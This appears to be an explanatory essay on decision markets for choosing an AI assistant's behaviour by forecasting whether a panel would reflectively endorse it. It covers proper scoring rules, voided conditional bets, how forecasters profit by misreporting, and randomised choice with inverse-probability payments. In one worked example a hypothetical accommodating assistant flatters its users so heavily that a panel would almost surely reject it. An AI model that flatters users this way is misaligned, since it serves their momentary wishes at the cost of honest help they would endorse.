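# Decision markets on reflective endorsement when only the chosen option is observed

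## Forecasting whether people would endorse a choice when only one choice is made

A decision market is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option a decision maker is considering. In each market, people bet on what will happen if the decision maker takes that option, and the decision maker uses the final prices to choose. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in the 1990s as a source of policy advice, and computer scientists have since worked out much of their theory. An AI developer could use one to decide how a system should behave. Forecasters would estimate the probability that people would approve of each candidate behaviour after careful thought if the developer adopted it. The developer would then adopt the behaviour with the highest estimated probability of approval.

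We can observe whether people endorse a behaviour only if it is adopted. Forecasts about the rejected candidates helped to rule them out, but those forecasts are never checked against an outcome. This changes forecasters' incentives to report one number rather than another, and it leaves some doubt about what even an honest forecast means.

### Alignment targets and reflective endorsement

An alignment target is what a developer builds an AI to serve or follow, such as a set of values, a written specification or the judgment of some group. In *How to specify an alignment target*, Juggins (2025) describes making a target in steps: start from a high-level idea such as helpfulness, write it out as a detailed specification that other people can read and argue about, and then turn the specification into material that a training process can use. Examples of such specifications are the constitution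 that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude and the Model Spec of its competitor OpenAI. Somebody also has to choose the target, and Juggins argues that power lies in making that choice. As of 2025, AI companies mostly decided what they thought best, under some cultural and legal pressure, although OpenAI had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. A decision market would be another way to choose a target from options that somebody has already written down.

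The standard for the selection is reflective endorsement, the approval that people give, or would give, after informed and careful thought rather than as a first reaction. The best-known historical example is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's extended wishes agree. In the simplest case, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A honours his request, but he will predictably regret the choice, and he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. In harder cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extended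 wishes become unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, as when somebody would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not given one.

In a later page on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Yudkowsky describes coherent extrapolated volition as far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI. He still gives a reason for liking standards of this type. People who disagree about how an AI should behave may agree on a procedure for finding out, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree that an experiment should settle the matter. But nobody can observe an extrapolated volition, and a bet needs an event that a referee can look up. A decision market therefore has to rely on real people with limited time to think instead of humanity's idealised self, which is a weaker but much more usable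 standard.

Considered judgment is too slow for a developer to wait for it before releasing something. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of study before he could say what the code of a safe AI should look like. When the verdict does come, it will concern only what the developer released. Deliberation is also expensive to repeat for every question. Juggins describes a proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike to record small, randomly selected groups of citizens deliberating on questions of value, then train a language model on the recordings to simulate deliberations on new questions. The simulated verdict is in effect a forecast of what a real assembly would decide. A market instead pays whoever predicts the verdict well. Hanson (1999), in *Decision Markets*, a talk at George Mason University, argued that most policy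 advice comes from people who lose nothing by being wrong, and cited studies in which orange-juice futures beat government forecasts and election markets beat polls.

### The candid and the accommodating assistant

Suppose a developer must release exactly one of two versions of an AI assistant. The candid version points out what it believes are the user's mistakes, whether or not the user asks. The accommodating version works within the user's own views and raises objections only on request. Before choosing, the developer announces a test. A panel of people will use the adopted version for a year, then go through structured deliberation with background material and the best arguments on each side. If the panel then approves of the assistant, that option counts as endorsed.

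The panel waits a year and deliberates before voting because quick reactions can mislead. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence from psychology and economics that people hold preferences in layers, from momentary wants to long-term commitments, and that these layers can conflict. A user might enjoy the accommodating assistant every day in March and judge in December that it had done no good. The developer also has to fix the wording of the panel's question in advance, because wording can affect answers. Kanwal and Tran recount that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its mortality rate, although the two figures carry the same information. Hanson also cautioned in his talk that decision markets work best where good measures exist for both the choice and the outcome. The panel's vote is a fairly good measure in the narrow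 sense that everyone can see the result, but a year with either assistant may also change what the panel members care about.

A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome on the supposition that the developer adopts a stated option. With two options and two outcomes, the forecasts fill a two-by-two table. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use the same layout for a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy. Each row adds up to 1, because the panel must either endorse or not endorse whatever the developer adopts. Suppose that the final forecasts are these:

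| Option | Endorsed | Not endorsed | What the developer observes a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.60 | 0.40 | Nothing; the row stays empty |
| Accommodating (adopted) | 0.80 | 0.20 | The panel's verdict, in one of the two cells |

A decision rule turns the final forecasts into a choice. The developer here follows the max rule, which always picks the option with the highest forecast, and so adopts the accommodating assistant. After a year the panel votes and the forecast of 0.80 resolves, meaning that the developer can score it against an observed outcome. The forecast of 0.60 for the candid assistant never resolves, so even if the panel rejects the accommodating one, the developer does not find out whether the candid one would have fared better.

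### Paying for an honest probability

For the row that does get an outcome, we still need a way to score a probability against a single verdict. A forecast of 0.80 is not wrong just because the panel said no. Suppose first that there is no choice to make, because the developer has already committed to the candid assistant and wants to know only whether the panel will endorse it. A forecaster believes the probability of endorsement is q and reports p, which may differ from q.

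An obvious payment scheme rewards exaggeration. It pays p dollars if the panel endorses the assistant and 1 − p dollars if it does not, where p is the forecaster's reported probability of endorsement. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.70 expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars from reporting 0.70, but 0.70 dollars from reporting 1.

The quadratic scoring rule repairs this. It pays

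- 1 − (1 − p)² if the panel endorses the option,
- 1 − p² if the panel does not.

A forecaster with belief q weighs the first payment by q and the second by 1 − q. The sum simplifies to

expected payment = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The report p appears only in the last term, the squared difference between the report and the forecaster's belief q. That term is zero when p = q and lowers the expected payment otherwise, so only an honest report maximizes the expected payment. The forecaster who believes the probability is 0.70 expects to earn 0.79 dollars by reporting 0.70, 0.78 dollars by reporting 0.60, and 0.70 dollars by reporting 1.

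Statisticians call payment formulas with this property proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome actually comes, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. A forecaster who has only beliefs to go on therefore expects to do best by reporting them. Chen and colleagues point out that a flat fee of five dollars for any forecast is proper, since honesty earns as much as anything else, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate. The squared error inside the quadratic rule is the Brier score, a standard measure for medical risk models among others. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) describes the same property in terms of error, which is smallest in expectation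 only when the prediction equals the true probability. Chen and colleagues scale the quadratic rule differently. For a yes/no outcome, their version equals twice the payment above, minus 1, which doubles every gain and loss but leaves the incentive unchanged.

All of this assumes a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to one half than the one they believe, and one who owns shares in the developer may care more about the value of those shares than about the payment.

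### From one forecaster to a market

Useful information about the panel will probably be scattered among many people. If the developer paid each of them under the quadratic rule, it would pay for the same information many times and still have to combine conflicting forecasts. Ordinary betting is weak in the opposite case, when a question interests few people and so attracts few trades. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, introduced market scoring rules to deal with both problems. The market keeps one public forecast, which anyone may replace. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so they earn money if they improved the forecast and lose money if they made it worse.

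The score of the earlier forecast is out of the newcomer's hands, so subtracting it does not alter which report is best. It does alter how much the newcomer can expect to earn. Let the market stand at p₀ and let a forecaster with belief q move it to q. From the formula above, the honest report has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q), and by the forecaster's own lights the old number has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (q − p₀)². The difference is

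expected gain = (q − p₀)².

A trader earns nothing by confirming the market's forecast. A trader who thinks the forecast is off by 0.10 expects to earn 0.01 dollars per dollar of stake, and doubling the error quadruples the expected profit.

Suppose the market on the candid assistant opens at 0.60. Ines, who has run user studies, thinks the forecast should be 0.70 and moves it there. Marek then thinks this is too high and lowers it to 0.65.

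| | If the panel endorses | If the panel does not endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, 0.60 to 0.70 | +0.0700 | −0.1300 |
| Marek, 0.70 to 0.65 | −0.0325 | +0.0675 |
| Net cost to the developer | +0.0375 | −0.0625 |

Ines can lose more than she can win, but she thinks she is more likely to win, and at her own odds she expects to gain 0.01. Marek expects a quarter of that because he moved the forecast half as far. The bottom row depends only on the opening and final forecasts, because everything in between cancels, so the developer's bill is capped however many people join in. With an opening forecast of 0.60 and a stake of 10,000 dollars, the developer pays at most 3,600 dollars, which happens if the forecast falls to zero and the panel says no. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sums up the advantage by saying that groups cost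 no more than individuals.

Participants can trade contracts instead of thinking in terms of scores. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains that an automated dealer can sell contracts that pay one dollar if the panel endorses the assistant, raising the price as people buy in a way that gives traders the same payoffs as a market scoring rule. The current price then serves as the current forecast.

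The guarantee of honesty applies to each report taken separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who plans to report again may gain by first posting a misleading number, letting others follow it, and then collecting the reward for correcting them.

### Hanson's proposal and the voided bet

The developer in the example has not yet committed to either assistant and needs forecasts for both. Hanson described a way to get such forecasts at least as early as April 1996, in a short web page called *Policy Markets*. His example was how to learn whether re-electing Bill Clinton as US president would make war more likely. People would bet on war in two markets. Bets in the first would be called off if Clinton lost, and bets in the second would be called off if he won. The first market's price estimates the probability of war if Clinton wins, the second's estimates it if he loses,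 and a voter can compare the two.

By 1999 Hanson was calling these arrangements decision markets and had widened the list of uses. The slides of his October talk pair gun control with crime, school vouchers with test scores, and the dismissal of a chief executive with the company's share price. The public, or the board, would read the prices as estimates of what each choice would lead to. For the two assistants, the proposal calls for two simultaneous markets, one on whether the panel will endorse the candid assistant and another on whether it will endorse the accommodating one. When they close, the developer looks at the final prices, adopts an assistant, and refunds every bet in the market for the other. Bets refunded because their condition did not occur are called voided. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) still defines a decision market as one prediction market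 per alternative, with all trades cancelled except those on the alternative chosen.

The refund is meant to make the bet conditional. A person who buys at 0.80 in the accommodating market risks money only if the developer adopts that assistant, so they don't need to guess which assistant the developer will adopt. Hanson's 1996 page shows how to get the same effect without refunds. One asset pays a dollar if the developer adopts the accommodating assistant, and another pays a dollar if the developer adopts it and the panel endorses it. If the first trades at 0.50 and the second at 0.40, the second price divided by the first, 0.80, is the market's probability of endorsement given adoption. A trader can swap 0.80 units of the first asset for one unit of the second. If the developer adopts the candid assistant, both assets are worthless and the swap has cost neither side anything.

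### Incentives and the meaning of the price

Chen and colleagues observe that Hanson proposed the idea without analysing the incentives it creates. Refunds alone do not discourage honest reports. Suppose Ines believes that the panel would endorse the candid assistant with probability 0.70, while the market has it at 0.60. If the developer chose between the assistants by coin toss, whatever the forecasts, she would have a 50% chance of a refund. Her expected gain would drop from 0.01 to 0.005, but 0.70 would still be her best report. In a decision market, however, the developer's choice depends on the forecasts. If the accommodating assistant is at 0.80 and the developer follows the max rule, Ines's honest report leaves the candid assistant in second place and earns her nothing, so she may do better by misreporting to change which assistant wins. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets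 With Good Incentives*, trace the problem to predictions about the options not taken, which become counterfactuals that nobody can score.

The other difficulty is that a conditional price reflects more than the effects of the choice, even if every forecaster is honest. A bet that stands only if the developer adopts the candid assistant is a bet about the circumstances in which the developer does so. If the developer will see the results of a private trial before deciding, adoption is itself a sign that the trial went well, and an accurate price will include that good news along with whatever the assistant does for its users. One of the 1999 slides warns of trouble when the decider knows more than the traders. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a later post by Hanson, whose term for government by decision markets is futarchy, calls this problem decision selection bias. It arises when new information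 comes out after traders set the price but before somebody decides.

Critics and defenders of decision markets sometimes conflate decision selection bias with incentives to bias, although Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, already listed them separately. Either can occur without the other. Forecasters can profit by tilting the choice even when the developer has no private information and decides the moment the markets close. If forecasters instead report exactly what they believe, the developer can still mistake a sign of a good decision for the effect of one.

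## Why forecasters gain by misreporting when the top-rated option always wins

Suppose the developer runs no market and instead pays one well-informed forecaster to report the chance that the panel would endorse the candid assistant and the chance that it would endorse the accommodating one. The developer then follows the max rule and adopts the assistant with the higher reported chance. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, gave the first formal treatment of forecasters whose forecasts determine a decision. They found that even a single forecaster who does not care which assistant wins can gain by misreporting.

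### A single forecaster prefers the predictable option

Their example uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper and pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. One version pays 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of that probability. Suppose the true chance of endorsement is 0.50 for the candid assistant and 0.25 for the accommodating one, and the forecaster knows both.

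If the forecaster reports honestly, the developer adopts the candid assistant. The forecaster gave each verdict a probability of 0.50, so the payment is 1 + log 0.50, or about 0.70 dollars. But the forecaster can instead report the true 0.25 for the accommodating assistant and a false 0.10 for the candid one. The developer then adopts the accommodating assistant, so the false 0.10 is never scored, and the forecaster expects 0.25 × 0.398 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.756 dollars.

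The lie pays because the panel's verdict on the accommodating assistant is easier to call. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster with belief q about the adopted assistant expects 1 − q(1 − q), which can be rewritten as

expected payment for an honest forecast = 0.75 + (q − 0.5)².

The forecaster's expected payment is lowest when the chance of endorsement is even, and rises as either outcome becomes more certain. Suppose the accommodating assistant flatters its users so heavily that the panel has only a 5% chance of endorsing it, while the candid one has a 60% chance. The forecaster expects 0.76 dollars if the developer adopts the candid assistant and 0.95 dollars if the developer adopts the flatterer. Reporting 0.05 for the flatterer and 0.01 for the candid assistant ensures that the developer adopts the flatterer. The forecaster therefore gains by steering a developer who wants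 an assistant people will approve of towards one the panel will almost certainly reject.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both symmetric, so they treat endorsement and rejection alike. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule works with the max rule. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, add that the same proof rules out the asymmetric rules then in the literature. Symmetric rules fail because strict properness makes the honest forecaster's expected payment a strictly convex function of q, and a symmetric convex curve has its lowest point at one half. If both assistants have a chance below one half, the forecaster therefore always expects to earn more when the worse one is chosen. If both are above, as with 0.60 and 0.80, the forecaster's interest happens to agree with the developer's.

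The quadratic rule does suit a developer who picks the option whose probability is farthest from 0.5. This is one of the odder decision rules in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), which works out which payment formulas fit which decision rules. The formula for this one rewards an honest forecaster by (q − 0.5)², which is the quadratic rule without its constant.

### Talking down a rival

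A market pays traders only for improving on the previous forecast, so they have no special reason to prefer an option whose verdict is predictable. They look for mispriced options, and they are paid for correcting a price only if the developer adopts that option.

The prices are again 0.60 for the candid assistant and 0.80 for the accommodating one. Chen and colleagues use the same figures in their example of a manager choosing which of two programmers to hire. Ines, the last to trade, believes the prices should be 0.70 and 0.80. An honest report would earn her nothing, because the accommodating assistant would still win and she would not have changed its price.

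Ines can do better by raising the candid price to 0.70 and also lowering the accommodating price from 0.80 to 0.65. The developer then adopts the candid assistant because its price is higher. Her bet on that assistant stands, and she expects to earn 0.01 dollars per dollar staked, or 100 dollars on a stake of 10,000 dollars. Her false forecast about the accommodating assistant costs her nothing, because the developer refunds every bet in that market. The developer ends up with an assistant whose chance of endorsement is ten percentage points lower.

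The same trick rewards a trader who finds that the favourite is overrated. In the later paper comparing solar with wind energy, Chen and colleagues describe a market that gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the trader reported this honestly, the company would choose wind, and the trader would be paid nothing for the information that changed its decision. So the trader lowers solar's estimate to one third, reports that wind has no chance, and expects to be paid for the solar correction after the company invests in solar.

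A forecaster who lowers the leading assistant's price can earn money from that correction only if the developer adopts that assistant anyway. Suppose the accommodating assistant is priced at 0.80 and the candid one at 0.60. Ines believes the candid price is correct but that the accommodating assistant's chance is only 0.50. If she reports this, the developer adopts the candid assistant, and she earns nothing because she left its price unchanged. If she also pushes the candid price down to 0.40, the developer releases the accommodating assistant, which she believes is worse, and she expects to earn (0.50 − 0.80)² = 0.09 dollars per dollar of stake.

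More generally, a last trader with belief q about an option priced at p expects to earn (q − p)² if the developer adopts that option. The trader can make almost any option the top-rated one by lowering the prices of all the others. So the most profitable option to promote is the one whose price was furthest from the trader's belief, whether or not people would endorse it.

### Talking up the weaker option

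Ines took a risk if she was not the last trader. Her manipulation left the accommodating assistant's price at 0.65, when its true chance was 0.80. A later trader who knows this can raise the price back to 0.80, which makes the developer adopt the accommodating assistant and earns that trader an expected (0.80 − 0.65)² = 0.0225 dollars. Ines then expects to lose money, because her bet against the accommodating assistant stands and her bet on the candid one is void. By her own estimates, the manipulation is worth trying only if the chance of such a correction is below about 31%.

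Othman and Sandholm found a manipulation that does not run this risk. Let the accommodating assistant stand at 0.80, which is correct, and let the candid assistant stand at 0.20 when its true chance is 0.75. An honest trader would raise the candid price to 0.75, see the developer adopt the accommodating assistant, and earn nothing for removing an error of 0.55. Ines raises it to 0.81 instead. The developer adopts the candid assistant, and she expects

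(0.75 − 0.20)² − (0.81 − 0.75)² = 0.3025 − 0.0036 = 0.2989.

The subtracted 0.0036 is what she loses by overshooting the truth. She could have avoided this loss by setting the candid price at 0.75 and lowering the accommodating one, but then a later trader would have had a reason to undo her changes.

Suppose a stream of perfectly informed traders arrives when the candid assistant is priced at 0.81 and the accommodating one at 0.80. They all know the candid price should be 0.75. But as soon as one of them corrects it, the accommodating assistant leads again, the developer adopts it, and the correction goes unscored. Traders can't earn anything on the accommodating assistant either, because its price was already right. To earn the full 0.0036 for correcting the error, a trader must also push the accommodating price below 0.75 at the same time, so that the developer still adopts the candid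 assistant. A trader who expects others to follow won't risk that, and if the last trader does it, the developer adopts the wrong assistant.

| | Talking down the accommodating assistant | Talking up the candid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True chances (candid, accommodating) | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Prices before | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| Prices after the manipulation | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.81, 0.80 |
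| Ines's expected gain if nobody corrects it | 0.0100 | 0.2989 |
| A later trader's gain from restoring the true prices | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Ines's expected result after that correction | −0.0225 | 0 |

Other traders' profit from correcting Ines's false price depends on which assistant she misprices. If she underprices the better one, restoring its price gets it adopted, so the correction earns money. But the correction is voided if she overprices the worse one, because restoring that assistant's price means it isn't adopted. Her own position is also safe, since she gets a refund if someone corrects the price out of public spirit.

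Chen and Kash point out that small disagreements can lead traders to move prices in such a market. A trader who believes the true chances are 0.74 for the candid assistant and 0.79 for the accommodating one can gain by moving at least one of the two prices, but honest reporting earns little. If the trader sets both prices to these beliefs, the developer adopts the accommodating assistant and the trader earns (0.80 − 0.79)² = 0.0001 dollars per dollar of stake, or one dollar on a stake of 10,000. Pushing the accommodating price below 0.74 and collecting on the candid one would earn 49 dollars on the same stake.

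### Why no payment formula makes every forecast honest

Othman and Sandholm showed that no formula can remove these incentives as long as the decision rule is deterministic, which means that the final forecasts completely determine the choice. The proof needs only two forecasters who disagree about the assistant that the developer does not adopt.

1. Ines and Marek both give the accommodating assistant a chance of 0.80. Ines gives the candid one 0.70 and Marek gives it 0.60. Whichever of the two reports the developer receives, the accommodating assistant wins.
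2. The payment may depend on the whole report, including the number for the candid assistant. Apart from the report, it can depend only on the panel's verdict on the accommodating assistant, since nothing else happens. Each report therefore comes with two possible payments, one for endorsement and one for rejection.
3. Ines and Marek both weigh those two payments by 0.80 and 0.20. They therefore agree on what Ines's report is worth, and they agree on what Marek's report is worth.
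4. Strict properness requires Ines to expect strictly more from her own report than from Marek's, and Marek to expect strictly more from his than from hers. They agree on both values, so this is impossible.

The argument applies to every deterministic rule because we can always find two reports that lead to the same choice and agree about the chosen assistant but differ about the other. To see this, suppose the forecast for each assistant can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, which makes nine possible reports. If no such pair existed, the rule could pick the candid assistant after at most three reports, one for each forecast of its chance, and the accommodating assistant after at most three more. At least three reports would then lead to no choice. The developer can avoid this problem only by giving every option some chance of adoption.

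### A weaker guarantee for a single forecaster

A developer with one forecaster may not need honesty about everything. It would be enough if the right assistant came out on top with an accurate forecast attached. Othman and Sandholm called a payment formula that secures this much quasi-strictly proper, and they constructed one for the max rule. For a forecast p of the adopted assistant, it pays

- 1 − (1 − p)² if the panel endorses the assistant,
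- −p² if the panel does not.

This is the quadratic rule with a fine of one dollar for a rejection. A forecaster with belief q about the adopted assistant expects

q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)².

The second term still reduces the payment for a false forecast of the adopted assistant. The new first term grows with that assistant's chance of endorsement. A forecaster who knows that the candid assistant has a 60% chance and the flatterer 5% now expects 0.36 dollars if the developer adopts the candid one and 0.0025 if it adopts the flatterer. In the logarithmic example, where the chances are 0.50 and 0.25, the forecaster now expects four times as much from the better assistant as from the worse. The forecaster therefore does best by getting the developer to adopt the better assistant and stating its chance correctly.

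The forecast for the runner-up can still be anything that keeps it in second place. If the accommodating assistant has a chance of 0.80, the forecaster earns 0.64 dollars whether the report for the candid one is 0.79, 0.60 or zero. The developer gets the right assistant but can't tell by how much it won, which might matter to somebody deciding whether to develop the loser further.

Chen and Kash corrected the definition because the original did not account for ties. If both assistants have a chance of 0.50, a forecaster can report 0.40 for one and lose nothing, because the developer adopts the other and pays for a correct forecast of it. Othman and Sandholm's formula therefore does not meet their original definition. The corrected definition requires the formula to make honesty at least as good as any other report, and strictly better than any that misstates the chance of an option the developer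 might then adopt.

Chen and Kash also extend the method to more than two outcomes. The developer assigns a value to each outcome, and the formula uses the expected value in place of the probability. If u is the share of panel members who approve, a forecaster who predicts a share of p would be paid 2pu − p². When u can only be 1 or 0, this formula gives the two payments above.

A developer who already leans toward one assistant has more difficulty rewarding honest forecasts. Suppose the developer adopts the accommodating assistant only if its forecast chance of endorsement is at least 0.10 higher than the other's. When the lead is exactly 0.10, a tiny change in the report switches the choice, so the forecaster must expect the same payment on both sides of the switch. Otherwise, it could gain by misreporting near that point. But if one payment formula covers both assistants, the expected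 payments differ because the chances of endorsement differ. For this reason, as Othman and Sandholm found, quasi-strict properness requires a deterministic rule to change its choice only where the probabilities are equal. Chen and Kash relax this requirement by allowing a different formula for each option.

### Why the weaker guarantee fails in a market

In a market, the one-dollar fine applies to both the new score and the old one whenever the panel rejects the assistant, so it cancels and no longer has any of the benefit it had with a single forecaster. When Ines raises the forecast for the candid assistant from 0.20 to 0.81, she gains 0.6039 dollars if the panel endorses the assistant and loses 0.6161 dollars if it does not, whichever of the two formulas the developer uses.

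Chen and Kash describe the difficulty more generally. In a decision market, a trader's report helps determine which assistant the developer adopts, and therefore which old forecast the trader has to beat. A trader would like to be measured against the worst one. Chen and Kash suggest that the market operator could occasionally choose a trader at random, perhaps once an hour or once a day, and pay that trader the full score without subtracting the old forecast's score. The quasi-strict formula would then work for that trader as it does for a single forecaster. Each such offer would add to the operator's cost. At a stake of $10,000, an honest forecast of an assistant with an 80% chance of endorsement would cost $6,400 on average, even if it only repeated the current price.

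Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule, every market of this type sometimes rewards traders for overstating a worse option's chance. If that option's true chance is only a little below the leader's price, a trader can put it in front by exaggerating slightly. The trader loses almost nothing by exaggerating and still earns a large reward for raising the price from a starting point that was far too low. Othman and Sandholm could not remove this incentive, so they looked for formulas that keep it small.

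With the quadratic rule, we can calculate how much harm talking up can do. Suppose the weaker option starts at price a and has a true chance of q, while the leader is correctly priced at b. Raising the weaker option's price just past b is profitable if (q − a)² is greater than (b − q)², which happens when q is above the midpoint between a and b. The developer's loss in the chance of endorsement, b − q, is then less than half the gap between the two prices, so it is always below 0.50. With prices of 0.20 and 0.80, Ines can profitably promote any candid assistant whose true chance exceeds 0.50, and the developer can lose up to 0.30.

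The logarithmic rule protects less against misreporting than the quadratic rule when a price starts near zero. If the candid assistant is priced at 0.001 and the accommodating one at 0.80, a forecaster profits from promoting the candid assistant when its true chance is above 0.40 under the quadratic rule, but above about 0.19 under the logarithmic rule.

No similar limit applies when the last trader lowers a rival option's price. Suppose the candid assistant is priced at 0.60 but its true chance of endorsement is 0.05, while the accommodating assistant is correctly priced at 0.80. A last trader who corrects the candid assistant's price to 0.05 and lowers the accommodating assistant's price below that causes the candid assistant to be chosen. The trader expects to earn 0.3025 dollars, and the chance of endorsement falls from 0.80 to 0.05.

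### When traders expect the market to correct itself

The calculations for understating a rival option assume that nobody trades afterwards, or that the trader behaves as if nobody will. A trader may instead be sure that the final prices will be right whatever anyone does now. Chen and Kash note that such a trader cannot expect to influence the choice, so any strictly proper scoring rule is enough to reward an honest forecast of the option that will win. That confidence is hardest to justify near the close of trading, when little time is left to correct a false price.

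One defence is to hide the closing time. Teschner and colleagues report that the American Civics Exchange, a market on political events, awarded prizes according to its prices at a fixed time each month and found that traders were moving those prices just before the deadline. The exchange switched to a random, unannounced closing time on the final day. This should discourage people from deliberately underrating a better option, since they can no longer be sure of making the last trade. It does much less to discourage them from overrating a worse one, because later traders earn nothing by correcting an inflated forecast.

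Teschner and colleagues also tested the theory with people recruited online, who traded on two urns. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100, and the participants knew the exact contents. In one version, a computer drew a ball from the urn with the higher final price and voided the other market. The design made manipulation easy. The screen showed the expected payout in each market, the researchers dropped nearly half of the applicants for failing a test of the rules, and manipulation earned about five times as much as honesty on average.

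When each market had only one trader, traders manipulated prices slightly. The worse urn ended with the higher price in 21.8% of cases, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns and traders had nothing to gain by lying. The combined pricing error in the two markets rose by about 6 points from a base of 33 in situations where traders could gain from manipulation, and did not rise detectably elsewhere. When the researchers put two informed traders in each market, they found no manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it.

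That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimated effect with two traders was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found with single traders. The urns also gave traders little opportunity to profit by talking up the worse option. Once the better urn stood at its correct price of 0.68, pushing the worse urn, which had a true chance of 0.32, past that price would have been profitable only if it started below about 0.07. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether traders would talk down the better urn, and the theory already predicts that a second informed trader makes this risky.

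ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, ran laboratory markets in which participants received private signals. The markets combined these signals, but how well they did so depended on whether the decision rule gave traders an incentive to be honest.

### Risk and interests outside the market

A manipulation that is profitable on average can still lose money. Ines expects to gain 100 dollars by reporting too low a forecast for the accommodating assistant, but she will either win 700 dollars or lose 1,300. An honest report would have earned her zero for certain. The theorems assume risk-neutral forecasters, who care only about the average payoff. A cautious trader might instead report honestly or stay out of the market.

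The theorems are more worrying because they also assume that forecasters have no stake in the choice. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* is still a standard warning for this reason. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites it for the finding that a neutral, fully informed trader can profit by causing a worse outcome. In a market on AI assistants, many of the best-informed people would not be neutral. Employees may have spent a year building one of the candidates, and user groups may have campaigned for the other. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payment formulas that compensate such forecasters for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests. Chen and colleagues point out that Boutilier assumes the choice does not affect the event being forecast. The panel's verdict on an assistant, however, plainly depends on which assistant the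 developer adopts.

A 2025 trial combined outside interests with weak penalties. Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, let 430 forecasters trade with play money on how much each of 22 projects would increase the assets deposited on its networks if it received a grant. The top five each received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* puts the winners' forecasts at about 200 million dollars too high in total. Its explanations include the lack of any real loss for inflated forecasts, possible anchoring on a starting figure, strategic trading to influence the top five places, and the interest of participating projects in their own grants. The forecasts for the fifth and sixth projects both rounded to 41.2 million dollars, so slightly inflating one of them could have decided who got the last grant. The trial cannot separate these causes, and the five high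 forecasts do not prove that anyone cheated.

Overpriced winners also appeared in a real-money market where the outcome was one person's judgment. The blockchain project Kleros ran markets on how its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films. Lesaege then watched the three with the highest prices, plus one picked at random and one he chose himself. According to Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), the top three had prices of 71, 70 and 67 on a scale of 100, and he rated them 27, 23 and 30. Traders who overstate weak options would produce this pattern, but so would honest traders who make random errors, because the highest of 16 imperfect forecasts is likely to be an overestimate. Kleros instead points to the scale, which compared each film with others Lesaege had rated. He is more likely to watch films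 he expects to like, and to remember and rate those he did like, so a typical film scores low.

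## Why honest forecasts require every option to have a chance of being chosen

Under the max rule, a trader who corrects the runner-up's price earns nothing, because the developer never tests the runner-up. The developer could instead choose an assistant at random, with odds that depend on the forecasts. With prices of 0.80 and 0.60, the accommodating assistant might get a 95% chance of release and the candid one a 5% chance. A decision rule has full support if it gives every option a probability above zero, whatever the forecasts are. Chen and colleagues proved that such a rule can make honest forecasts the most profitable, as long as the developer also adjusts the payments to the odds. They also proved that no payment formula makes honesty strictly best if the final forecasts can ever leave an option with no chance of being chosen.

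### Dividing the payment by the chance of the draw

After the panel's verdict, the developer scores each forecast of the released assistant with a strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic one, and divides the score by d, the probability with which it drew that assistant. Forecasts of the other assistant earn nothing. Under this inverse-probability payment, the score is multiplied by 20 if the released assistant had a 5% chance of being drawn, and by about 1.05 if it had a 95% chance.

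Write d₁ and d₂ for the chances of the two assistants, and E₁ and E₂ for the ordinary score a forecaster expects if the developer releases each of them. Then

expected payment = d₁ × (E₁ / d₁) + d₂ × (E₂ / d₂) = E₁ + E₂.

The chances cancel, so the forecaster expects to earn as much as in two separate prediction markets, each on an assistant the developer was certain to test. Honesty maximizes both E₁ and E₂, so it maximizes their sum. A forecaster can still change the odds by changing the forecasts, but the change in odds no longer affects the expected payment. The same holds for any number of options and for a market scoring rule.

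Chen and colleagues compare the developer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. Students have reason to work equally hard on every question only if each one might be graded and those less likely to be graded carry proportionally more marks.

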